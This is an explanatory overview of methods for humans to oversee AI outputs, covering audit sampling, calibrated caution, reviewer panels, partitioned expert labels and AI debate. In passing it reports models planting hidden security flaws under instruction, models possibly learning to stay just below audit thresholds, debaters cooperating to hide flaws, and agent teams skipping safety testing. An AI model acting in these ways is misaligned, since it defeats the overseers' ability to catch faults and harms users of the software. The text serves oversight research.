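DeCCaF treats a reviewer's hundredth case of the day like the first. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, which also counts how many cases the person has already handled, to allow for fatigue. It learns when to defer by trial and error, within upper and lower limits on the person's share of the work. In one test, the AI classified about 65% of images correctly, while the simulated person's accuracy started at 70% to 90% and could fall to 40% to 50%. Past a certain point, the AI was more accurate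 even on fairly hard images, so it made sense to save the person's attention for the cases where it would help most.

FALCON beat the competing methods on four sets of images, whatever share of the work went to the AI. But Zhang and colleagues trained and tested it on the same general form of fatigue curve, and the simulated person never recovered during a session. The experiments show that planning around fatigue helps if fatigue roughly follows the expected pattern. They don't show that it helps in code review, where a tired reviewer may also have no trustworthy AI verdict to rely on instead.

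### Why some checks should stay random

If people read only the outputs that a scorer rates as risky, they cannot find out what it misses. A new kind of security hole that looks like ordinary code would get a low score every time. The reviewers would keep finding the familiar problems, and the scorer would appear to be working well.

An AI system might also learn during training to keep its outputs just below the threshold. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* looked for this and found no sign of it on a large scale. However, targeted audits covered 8.2% of attempts instead of the planned 5%, because the model's outputs changed during training in ways that triggered more audits. Random audits stayed at the planned rate and improved the model about as much per audit.

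The usual solution is to give suspicious outputs a higher chance of review while keeping the chance above zero for every other output. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) compares several designs of this kind. One gives equal weight to uniform sampling and sampling in proportion to a model's uncertainty, and another sets a minimum audit probability for every item.

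A sample chosen this way contains too many bad outputs to be representative, but a simple correction fixes that. Suppose the software company's scorer flags 5,000 of the 100,000 changes as risky. The reviewers read 1,000 of the flagged changes and 1,000 of the rest, choosing at random within each group.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |
| Changes read | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
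| Defects found | 124 | 4 | 128 |
| Changes that each reading represents | 5 | 95 | |
| Estimated defects | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

The raw defect rate in the sample is 128 out of 2,000, or 6.4%. The company corrects this by multiplying each defect by the number of changes its reading represents, which gives 124 × 5 + 4 × 95 = 1,000 defects, or 1% of all changes. In this method, called inverse-probability weighting, a change with probability π of selection counts 1/π times if the reviewers select it and zero times otherwise, so on average it counts exactly once. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the scorer is inaccurate. The company only has to know the selection probabilities and make sure none is zero.

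*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends random human audits with known probabilities as the default way to measure how often agents fail, wherever there is money for human review. In its method, a model makes a prediction for every output, and the audited outputs are used to correct for errors in the predictions. The resulting failure rate estimate is unbiased even if the model is wrong, as long as the audit probabilities are fixed beforehand.

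In the worked example, the reviewers find about six times as many defects as they would with a random sample. Their estimate of the total is also slightly more precise, with a typical error of about 190 defects compared with 220 for the random sample. Most of that error comes from the unflagged group, where finding one more defect would raise the estimate by 95. If the reviewers read only 100 unflagged changes, each would represent 950, and the typical error would grow to about 600. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) warns that estimates can become unstable in this way when some selection probabilities are small.

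Uneven sampling can also make an estimate worse. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on an exam-style test from 200 human labels, after sorting the answers into groups by the model's confidence. Giving every group the same number of labels led to a typical error of 4.56 percentage points, because small groups received more labels than they needed. Giving each group labels in proportion to its size cut the error to 2.46 points. A company that only wants to know its defect rate may do best with something close to a plain random sample.

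The reviewers' chance of reading at least one of the ten severely harmful changes depends on how many the scorer flags. If it flags seven, the chance is about 80%, compared with 18% under purely random sampling. If it flags none, the chance drops to 10%, and it would be zero without the random part of the sample.

### Letting results set the level of caution

It is hard to know in advance how cautious a system should be. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose Calibrated Collective Oversight, a method that adjusts the level of caution as results come in.

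At each step, an AI agent considers several actions and gives each one a usefulness score, *U*. One of the options is a cautious fallback, *a*₀, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. A group of overseers, who may be much weaker AI models, also score every action. The penalty for an action *a* is the total difference between the overseers' scores for that action and for the fallback:

Δ(*a*) = Σ |*qᵢ*(*a*) − *qᵢ*(*a*₀)|

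where *qᵢ* is the score from overseer *i*. The system takes the action with the highest value of *U*(*a*) − *λ*Δ(*a*), in which *λ* sets the level of caution.

Suppose an action has a usefulness of 0.9 and the fallback has 0.3. Two overseers give the fallback 0.9 and 0.8, and the action 0.5 and 0.7. The penalty is the sum of the differences, 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. If *λ* is 1, the action scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which beats the fallback. If *λ* is 2, it scores 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, and the system falls back. The overseers do not have to agree on the best action, or even understand it fully, as long as their scores change when something is wrong.

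After each step, the system adds *η*(*ℓ* − *α*) to *λ*. Here *ℓ* is 1 if the action turned out to be bad and 0 otherwise, *α* is the failure rate the principal will tolerate, and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. With *α* at 5% and *η* at 0.3, each failure raises *λ* by 0.285 and each success lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen successes cancel out one failure, so the failure rate settles at about one in 20 or below.

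Overman and Bayati prove that after *T* steps the average failure rate is at most

*α* + ((*λ̄* − *λ*₀)/*η* + 1)/*T*

where *λ*₀ is the starting level of caution and *λ̄* is the level at which the system always chooses the fallback. If these are 3 apart and *η* is 0.3, the rate can exceed the target by up to 11 percentage points after 100 steps, but only by 1.1 points after 1,000. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary has chosen.

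They tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions with different amounts of effort. On average, it was told to hide a security flaw in the most thorough solution half the time. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each solution after seeing four random files from the project. The least thorough solution was always honest and served as the fallback.

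When the system always took the most thorough solution, 55% of its choices contained a planted flaw and 29% solved the problem. With a 5% target, exactly 5% contained a flaw, but only 14.3% solved the problem. Always taking the fallback would have solved 12% with no flaws. The method met its safety target, but at this setting oversight added only 2.3 percentage points to the fallback's solve rate.

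The results were better in a text-based adventure game that records unethical choices. With a target violation rate of 15%, the actual rate was 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for an unrestrained agent, and both agents earned about the same reward. With a target of 5%, the rate after 100 steps was 6.2%, slightly above the target, which the bound allows in short runs.

The guarantee holds even if the overseers cannot tell bad actions from good ones, because failures then push *λ* up until the system mostly chooses the fallback. With better overseers, the system keeps more of the useful actions. But the guarantee requires learning whether each action was bad. The researchers knew this because they had planted the flaws themselves. The software company would know it for only the 2% of changes that its reviewers read.

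Random audits might fill part of that gap. Overman and Bayati show that the failure rate still reaches the target, though more slowly, when the feedback has random errors that average to zero. Weighted audit results have errors of this kind. But at a 2% audit rate, each failure reviewers found would count 50 times, so *λ* would swing widely. The method also limits the average failure rate, not the worst failure. A 1% target would allow 1,000 bad changes a month, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

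### Auditing what people understand

Random sampling is better suited to widespread problems. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to detect one such problem, a loss of understanding among AI researchers. Each audit would cover one contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. A single contribution may include hundreds of code changes.

The auditors would have a limited budget and wide freedom in how to spend it. They could pick contributions that are important or new, or that show signs of little human review. Some of the audits should be random or spread across the company's teams to reveal trends. After preparing an audit, the auditors could drop it as unnecessary and record why, but not if it had been randomly selected.

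Catching a failure takes more random audits when failures are rarer. If a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits, and Bodkin and colleagues say that warning signs then become important for choosing what to audit.

An audit would resemble the oral examination of a doctoral thesis and might last up to 90 minutes. The contributors would get little notice, so they could not study for it. They could use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. For each important aspect of the contribution, at least one person would have to show that they understand it. The contributors would need to know the design, the code and the reasons for their decisions thoroughly, and be familiar with the results. They would not have to explain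 why a neural network behaves as it does, because often nobody knows.

The possible grades are a pass, a conditional pass with gaps to fix by a deadline, and a failure. A failure would stop the release of everything that depends on the contribution, including for use inside the company, until the contributors had put it right. After repeated failures, the team would lose its permission to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. Individuals should face no discipline or bad performance reviews. Penalising the organisation instead gives managers a reason to leave time for understanding and gives staff less reason to bluff.

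Companies might still weaken the audits under competitive pressure, and auditors who depend on a company for income or access might judge it too leniently. Bodkin and colleagues prefer external auditors whom the company does not choose, with a separate board to supervise them and hear appeals.

Nobody has yet tried the idea. The proposed pilot would consist of at least 22 audits over three months and take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. Even if all 22 contributions passed, as many as 13% of the company's contributions could still fail an audit. Bodkin and colleagues also concede that a pilot without failures could not show whether the staff understood their work or the test was too easy.

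## How should the reviewing be divided among many people?

With 2,000 reviews a month, the software company can have one person read each of 2,000 changes, or have three people read each of about 667. The first plan covers more changes, while the second lets reviewers correct one another. The better choice depends on what the company wants from the reviews and on whether its reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. This assumes the reviewers are honest. A panel with dishonest members needs other safeguards.

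### More outputs or more opinions

Suppose that reviewers have time for 2,000 readings in total, that each reviewer catches 80% of the defects they read, and that 1% of changes are defective. If one person reads each change, the reviewers see 20 defects and find 16. If three people read each change and the majority decides, they see 6.7 defects. At least two of the three catch a given defect with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, so they find about six. Even if one objection were enough to reject a change, they could find at most 6.7.

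The same holds for any number of readers. Tripling the readers per change at most triples the chance that somebody catches a particular defect, and it cuts the number of changes read to a third. So when reviewers pick changes at random, reading an unread change finds, on average, at least as many defects as rereading one.

Rereading can be worthwhile when the company knows where defects are concentrated. In the earlier example, a scorer flagged 5,000 changes, of which 12.4% were defective, compared with 0.4% of the rest. A flagged change that one reviewer has passed still has about a 2.8% chance of being defective, seven times the rate among unflagged changes. If reviewers had read every flagged change once and still had time, they would find more defects by rereading the ones that passed than by starting on the unflagged changes.

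The stronger case for repetition is that it makes each verdict more reliable. Suppose that reviewers also wrongly reject 5% of sound changes.

| Plan for 2,000 reviews | Changes covered | Defects found | Sound changes rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 2,000 | 16 | 99 | 14% |
| Three readers, majority decides | 667 | 6 | 5 | 55% |
| One reader, plus two more if the first rejects | 1,794 | 14 | 9 | 61% |

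With one reader, 99 of the 115 rejections are mistakes. That may be tolerable if an engineer can dismiss a false alarm quickly, but the rejections would be poor training data for an AI system, because most of the code labeled bad would be good. The third plan, in which a rejection stands if at least one of the two extra readers agrees, keeps most of the coverage and produces the most reliable rejections, but nobody rechecks a change that the first reader wrongly approved.

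It also makes sense to collect several labels on each planted test item, since a wrong answer key would penalise careful reviewers. But many uses of labels depend on totals or averages, where random mistakes partly cancel out. For these, the evidence favours labelling more items over labelling each item more times. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that studies with one rating on each document ranked systems more consistently than studies with two ratings on each of half as many documents. In all 15 labelling budgets simulated in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), spreading labels across more items did better than concentrating them on fewer. Extra labels on the same item did help, but the second helped only about a third as much as the first.

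### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The case for asking several people goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who proved in 1785 that a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. He assumed that each voter is right more often than not and errs independently of the others.

As a simple model of correlated errors, suppose that with probability *ρ* all the reviewers reach the same verdict on a defect, because they share a blind spot or an insight, and that otherwise they judge independently. The correlation between any two reviewers' errors is then *ρ*. The table shows how often a majority catches a defect if each reviewer alone would catch 80% of defects.

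| Correlation (*ρ*) | 1 reviewer | 3 reviewers | 9 reviewers | Unlimited reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 86% | 91% | 92% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

At a correlation of 0.4, nine reviewers do only slightly better than three independent ones. An unlimited number would still miss 8% of defects, because every reviewer misses those.

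A standard formula from survey statistics converts a panel of *v* correlated voters into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = *v* / (1 + (*v* − 1)*ρ*)

As *v* grows, this number approaches 1/*ρ* and never exceeds it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges decided how pairs of sentences were logically related, and the right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes, and any larger panel of the same sort would be worth at most 2.6.

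The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, whereas a majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The majority beat the average judge, who was right about 68% of the time, but barely beat the best one. Even among unanimous verdicts, 9.1% were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

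*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for product labels in online shops, where 21 AI judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still outperformed each of its members, so a panel can help even when its judges are correlated. Judges from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 across families. Adding a judge from a different family therefore helps more than adding one with a reworded prompt, though still much less than adding an independent judge would.

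Errors are probably less correlated in human panels. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which implies correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16. But this comparison favours people, because the human majority also defined the right answers. The estimate also treats annotators as interchangeable, so it cannot detect habits that some of them share.

Some of the correlation comes from the work itself, because a subtle defect is hard for everyone to spot. In the experiment with silent defects, participants fixed 75% of the defects in one task and only 8% in another. If three such people voted independently, a majority would catch the easier defect 84% of the time but the harder one less than 2% of the time. On defects that most reviewers miss, majority voting is worse than asking one person. Rejecting a change after a single objection would raise the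 chance of catching the harder defect to 22%, but would also cause more false alarms. A company that worries about subtle security holes should therefore investigate an objection even if only one reviewer raises it.

### When there is no agreed right answer

The discussion so far has treated every output as either defective or sound. But many review questions have no correct answer, such as whether an agent should be allowed to install new software without asking. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) distinguishes these cases. When a correct label exists, a panel is the best available substitute for it. When none exists, the panel expresses preferences, and a manager who finds too little agreement may conclude that people would see no rule as legitimate.

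A review panel's verdicts can depend heavily on who sits on it. In Turan's study, three simulated reviewers judged which of 125 actions were risky. Their agreement was 0.52 on the kappa scale, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The cautious reviewer and one who was strict about compliance agreed fairly well, at 0.71, but the pragmatic reviewer agreed with them much less, at 0.42 and 0.47. A majority vote among these three will usually be cautious, and replacing one cautious member with a second pragmatist could reverse many verdicts without anyone making a mistake.

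In such cases, a majority vote amounts to a small opinion poll. If 60% of suitable reviewers would approve an action, a panel of three approves it only 65% of the time, while a panel of about 100 approves it 98% of the time.

When people disagree about the right judgement, it can be better to collect many ratings of a few items than to follow the usual advice and collect a few ratings of many. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations based on 350 chatbot conversations, all rated for safety by the same 123 people. The simulations compared a model that gave the same mix of ratings as people did with one that had 30% of its ratings scrambled, to find how many human ratings it took to tell the two apart. A measure that used the whole spread of opinion needed 1,000 ratings, and worked best with 100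 people rating each of ten conversations. A measure that used only the most common rating needed 5,000, with 40 people per conversation. For social media comments, however, a single rating per comment was enough for measures that used only the most common rating.

Pandita and colleagues also criticise the common practice of collecting three to five labels and publishing only the winning one, because it treats real disagreement as noise. A principal who cares about the disagreement should keep the individual votes. If reviewers differ mainly in how much risk they will accept, more votes will not resolve the disagreement. The principal has to decide how much risk is acceptable and tell the reviewers, who can then be right or wrong about whether an action fits that policy.

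### Dividing the work by expertise

Reviewers differ in what they know as well as in what they will tolerate, which limits how evenly a company can share the work. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial at Meta with 28,000 developers. Meta's software suggests reviewers for each code change, and the new version ranked people higher if they had less reviewing to do. Developers often skipped the top suggestion when that person lacked the right experience. The workload of the top-ranked reviewer fell by 18%, about a quarter of the drop predicted by a test on past data, and changes did not get through review any faster.

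Dividing the reviewing is harder when no single person knows enough to judge the output. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) starts from the observation that a specialist can often rule out their own field without knowing the right answer. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease but have no idea what it is. The method asks each expert for one narrow judgement about the whole task, rather than splitting it into easier subtasks as some other methods do.

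The method applies to questions with *K* possible answers, each belonging to one specialist's field. For each question, the principal picks a specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer lies in that person's field. A "yes" identifies the correct answer and is called an ordinary label, while a "no" rules out one answer and is called a complementary label.

Complementary labels are enough to estimate the AI system's accuracy, *A*. Let *w* be the share of "no" cases in which the system's answer was not the option that the specialist ruled out. When the system is right, which happens with probability *A*, its answer never matches the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of them. Its answer therefore escapes with probability 1 − 1/(*K* − 1), or (*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1). Together these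 give

*w* = *A* + (1 − *A*)(*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1)

and solving for *A* gives

*A* = (*K* − 1)*w* − (*K* − 2)

Replacing *w* with the share observed in a sample gives an unbiased estimate of *A*.

For example, suppose an AI system assigns 1,000 patients to cardiology, neurology, oncology or gastroenterology. If a randomly chosen specialist reviews each case, the specialists should say "yes" in about 250 cases and "no" in 750. If in 50 of those 750 the system had named the field that the specialist ruled out, then *w* is 700/750, or 93.3%, and *A* is 3 × 0.933 − 2 = 80%. In those 750 cases, the specialists expose only a third of the system's mistakes, so 50 exposed mistakes imply about 150 in total, or 20%.

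The formula depends on choosing the specialist at random. Suppose a receptionist always consulted the specialist in the wrong field most easily mistaken for the right one, and the system chose that field every time it made a mistake. The specialists would then catch all 150 mistakes, but the formula would still multiply them by three and put the accuracy at 40%.

The multiplication also magnifies sampling error. Matching the precision of one ordinary label takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* complementary labels, which is 3.5 in this example. The estimate from the 750 "no" answers has a typical error of about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for 750 full diagnoses. Combining it with the estimate from the 250 "yes" answers, with more weight on the more precise estimate, reduces the error to 1.9 points. The 1,000 narrow judgements then give the same precision as about 460 full diagnoses,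 which is very useful if nobody can make a full diagnosis. But with 16 fields and a system that is right only 20% of the time, it takes 71 complementary labels to match one ordinary label.

Yin and colleagues tested the estimates on tasks with known answers. On a set of medical exam questions, an AI system got 92.7% right. The estimate from 300 ordinary labels was 92.9%, with a typical error of 1.5 points. Adding three times as many complementary labels gave an estimate of 91.9%, with a typical error of 1.1 points. On financial reports from companies in 16 industries, the typical error was 2.9 points with ordinary labels, 2.6 with both kinds combined, and 5.9 with complementary labels alone, even though there were 15 of them for each ordinary label.

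The researchers also used complementary labels to guide an automated search for better ways of organising AI agents. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on science questions, maths problems and medical abstracts. That result is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried two ways of scoring and reported whichever performed better.

These experiments tested only the mathematics, because the researchers generated the labels from the answer keys instead of asking specialists. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula is sensitive to those mistakes. If the specialists in the example wrongly said "no" to 5% of the cases in their own field, the estimated accuracy would fall from 80% to about 76%. Fields also overlap, and many questions have no fixed list of answers. The approach might still suit some parts of software work. For instance, when a service fails and nobody knows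 why, the engineers responsible for each component can often say that the fault is not in theirs.

### When responsibility is shared

Adding reviewers can also make each of them work less hard. People in a group tend to do less because somebody else could act, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

People do not always search less hard when they believe someone else is checking the same items. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to search simulated mammograms for a hidden letter, which appeared in only a tenth of the images. People who worked alone found 40% of the letters. Others believed that a partner was inspecting the same images but could not see the partner's results. They searched just as hard as people working alone, and each pair together found 71%. Two people searching separate sets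 of images would still have found slightly more letters in total. If each set contained 100 letters, they would have found 80 of the 200, while a pair searching the same set would have found 71 of 100.

In a second experiment, the second inspector could see marks that the first had supposedly made. These second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors, but this was not significantly less than the 7.6 seconds spent by people working alone. Cymek also reviews experiments in which pairs of people monitored an automated chemical plant. In one, each person did so much less checking that the pair together checked no more than one person did alone. Hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer is an easy precaution that also helps keep their errors independent.

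Another precaution is to name the person responsible for each review. Code authors at Meta sometimes ask a whole team to review a change, so each member can assume that a colleague will do it. In a trial with 12,500 authors, Rigby and colleagues had the software also assign one of the three most suitable reviewers at random. Changes spent 11.6% less time in review, and reviewers spent no less time looking at each one. The trial did not measure how many defects they caught.

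AI agents show a similar pattern. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of a manager and eight coders on the same programming jobs, with all agents in each comparison running on the same model. One job was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep average costs below $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most five for the remaining two.

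The researchers had another model read the agents' records and found that teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, even though each team had nine agents who could have done so. Teams were also less likely to notice that the program was missing patients, and less likely to attempt a repair when they did notice. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but this doesn't prove that they caused it, because the researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them.

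The most reliable remedy they tried was to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. The table shows average gains over the ordinary team, in percentage points. The second job was to build a news recommender that avoids misinformation.

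| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24 | +12 |
| Team with group chat | +13 (not significant) | +4 |
| Team with safety lead | +26 | +2 (not significant) |
| Team with safety document | +15 | +5 |
| Team with lead and document | +32 | +9 |

A safety lead may not be enough on its own, since it made little difference in the news recommender job. There, differences in testing and repair explained only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant. The document helped in both jobs without making agents test more, probably because it made each coder more cautious. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

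A safety lead also has only one agent's capacity, so the role suits a check that a single agent can carry out, such as running the finished program on real data. It would not help with reading 100,000 separate changes.

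## How does debate let a person judge a long argument by reading little of it?

Sampling and sharing determine who reads which outputs, but each reader still has to read those outputs in full. Debate is meant to shorten the reading. Two AI systems study the whole output and argue about it, and the judge follows only their argument.

### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game with five steps:

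1. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each of them states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, for instance whoever made the most useful true statement.
5. One agent's gain is the other's loss (the game is "zero-sum"), and training pushes each agent to win as often as possible.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge never sees a full comparison of beaches, weather and prices. Alice would lose by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, because Bali was a good enough reply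 to Alaska.

The agents choose what to argue for, unlike contestants in a debating competition, and they may give the same answer. An agent can win by refuting just one of its opponent's points, which keeps the debate short because the judge doesn't have to weigh every point that either side raised.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, an agent facing a capable opponent does best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

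"AI Safety via Debate" proposes debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. An agent that has learned to win debates should give answers that would hold up under debate, so its users could later take its opening answer and skip the rest of the debate. But a reviewer could also hold a debate about a single output, such as a code change awaiting approval.

### One path through 1,024 claims

The saving is easiest to see when a question breaks down into many small claims. The following example is invented, but works like one Irving and colleagues give about counting prime numbers.

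The software company wants to know how many of the 1,024 files in a program handle customers' data. Alice says 300, but the true number is 312. Someone would have to open all 1,024 files to check her answer directly.

In a debate, Alice has to divide the total between the first 512 files and the last 512. Alice says 150 and 150. These numbers must add up to 300, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob has examined the files and points to the second half, where the true number is 162. Alice must now divide the 150 between two groups of 256 files, and Bob again picks a group where the number is wrong. Each choice halves the number of files in dispute:

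1,024 → 512 → 256 → 128 → 64 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

After ten choices, one file is left. Alice's claim about it is false, because at each step Alice could decide where to put the error but could not get rid of it. The judge sees that Alice was wrong after checking ten additions and reading that one file.

If Alice had given the correct total and told the truth about every group, Bob would have had no false number to point to. The last file would have matched what Alice said, whichever path Bob chose.

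Doubling the number of files adds only one choice, so a program with a million files would need about 20. Random checks are much weaker here. If Alice had misclassified one file, a person who opened ten of the 1,024 at random would have less than a 1% chance of finding it.

The debaters still have to examine all the files, because otherwise Bob cannot find the wrong half. In a debate, AI systems do most of the reading, and a person uses their disagreement to decide where to look.

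Many arguments don't divide so neatly. The case for approving a code change, for example, may combine a dozen weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that one agent could summarise the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work when the pieces combine in a way as simple as addition, but are unsure about other cases.

### What the theory promises

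Irving and colleagues also prove that, in principle, debate lets a judge settle questions far too hard for the judge to answer alone. The proof uses complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. The proof replaces the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size, such as the square or the cube.

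On its own, this program can answer only questions in the class P, which it can work out directly. If an agent gives it a solution, it can also answer questions in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check. A large sudoku, for example, may be hard to solve, but a completed one is easy to check.

A second agent extends this further. Suppose that Alice makes a statement *x* about a question *q*, Bob replies with *y*, and the program *H* then accepts or rejects Alice's case. Alice can be sure of winning if

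∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

In words, there is some statement *x* such that, for every reply from Bob, the program accepts. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every". If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

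The proof takes only a few lines. According to a standard theorem, every PSPACE problem can be written as an alternating chain like this, with a polynomial-time check at the end. If Alice chooses the "there is" values and Bob the "for every" values, the chain becomes a debate that Alice can always win when the answer is yes and Bob when it is no. Similarly, a beginner at the board game Go can't tell which opening move is best, but can watch two excellent players finish the game and count the score.

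The theorem assumes that both agents always find their best move, however much computation that takes, and that the judge never makes a mistake in the final check. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debate might narrow to one logical step that the judge could check without knowing what the terms mean. They admit that people may not be able to do this reliably, and offer the theorem as an analogy rather than a guarantee.

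*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) points out that debate also assumes one of the two agents is truthful. If both agents miss the same flaw, or cooperate to hide it, neither will show it to the judge. Even an honest agent may be unable to find the flaw in a deliberately tangled argument. This problem has led to newer protocols, such as the one in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026).

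### Shorter reading, but still one verdict per debate

If judging a debate took ten minutes, the software company's 20 reviewers could judge 19,200 changes a month instead of 2,000, or 19% instead of 2%. Ten minutes is realistic for simple questions. People spent about 11 minutes on each session about a health claim in one study (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*). Code changes could easily take longer.

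That would be a large improvement, but 80,800 changes would still have no human verdict. Debate raises each reviewer's capacity, *k*, without reducing the number of outputs, *n*.

### Debates about a text the judge has not read

The first experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits and a judge program that saw only six pixels of each. When the pixels were random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, and the honest agent won on 88.9% of the images. The liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it. Without that rule, the honest agent won only 74.4% of the time, which supports the idea that agents should commit to an answer before they argue.

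Later studies used questions about science fiction stories that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote short passages, and the judge could tell which quotes were genuine. The studies usually compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for an answer that is right half the time.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people played every role, and many of them were on a university debating team. Sessions averaged about 1,000 words, less than a fifth the length of a typical story. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models.

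| Debaters and judges | Right with debate | Right with consultancy | Right without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% | Not measured |
| AI debaters, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| AI debaters, AI judges (Khan and colleagues) | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as a debater and found no difference between debate and consultancy, perhaps because GPT-4 argued less well than the students. Their analysis of the errors in human debates is encouraging. In 46% of the errors, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence that a better debater might have found. In 33%, the judge had ended the session too early.

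### Does the honest side do better?

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because half of the time the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that the judge's accuracy is also the wrong thing to measure. They imagine a protocol in which the judge always believes an AI system's answer. The judge would usually be right, because current models usually tell the truth, but would not be overseeing anything. In a quick check on school maths questions, one model chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

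They propose a measure called the agent score difference, which is the extra reward an agent gets for arguing for the truth:

ASD = log *p*⊤ − log *p*⊥

Here *p*⊤ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after an agent argues for it, and *p*⊥ is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after an agent argues for it. The two probabilities come from separate sessions, so they need not add up to 1.

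Suppose that a judge believes a truthful consultant with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6. The difference in reward is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29, so a consultant gains only slightly by being honest. If the judge believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero. In a debate between identical agents who speak simultaneously, the judge hears the same two cases whichever agent is lying. If the judge gives the true answer probability 0.8, the false one gets 0.2, and the difference is about 1.39.

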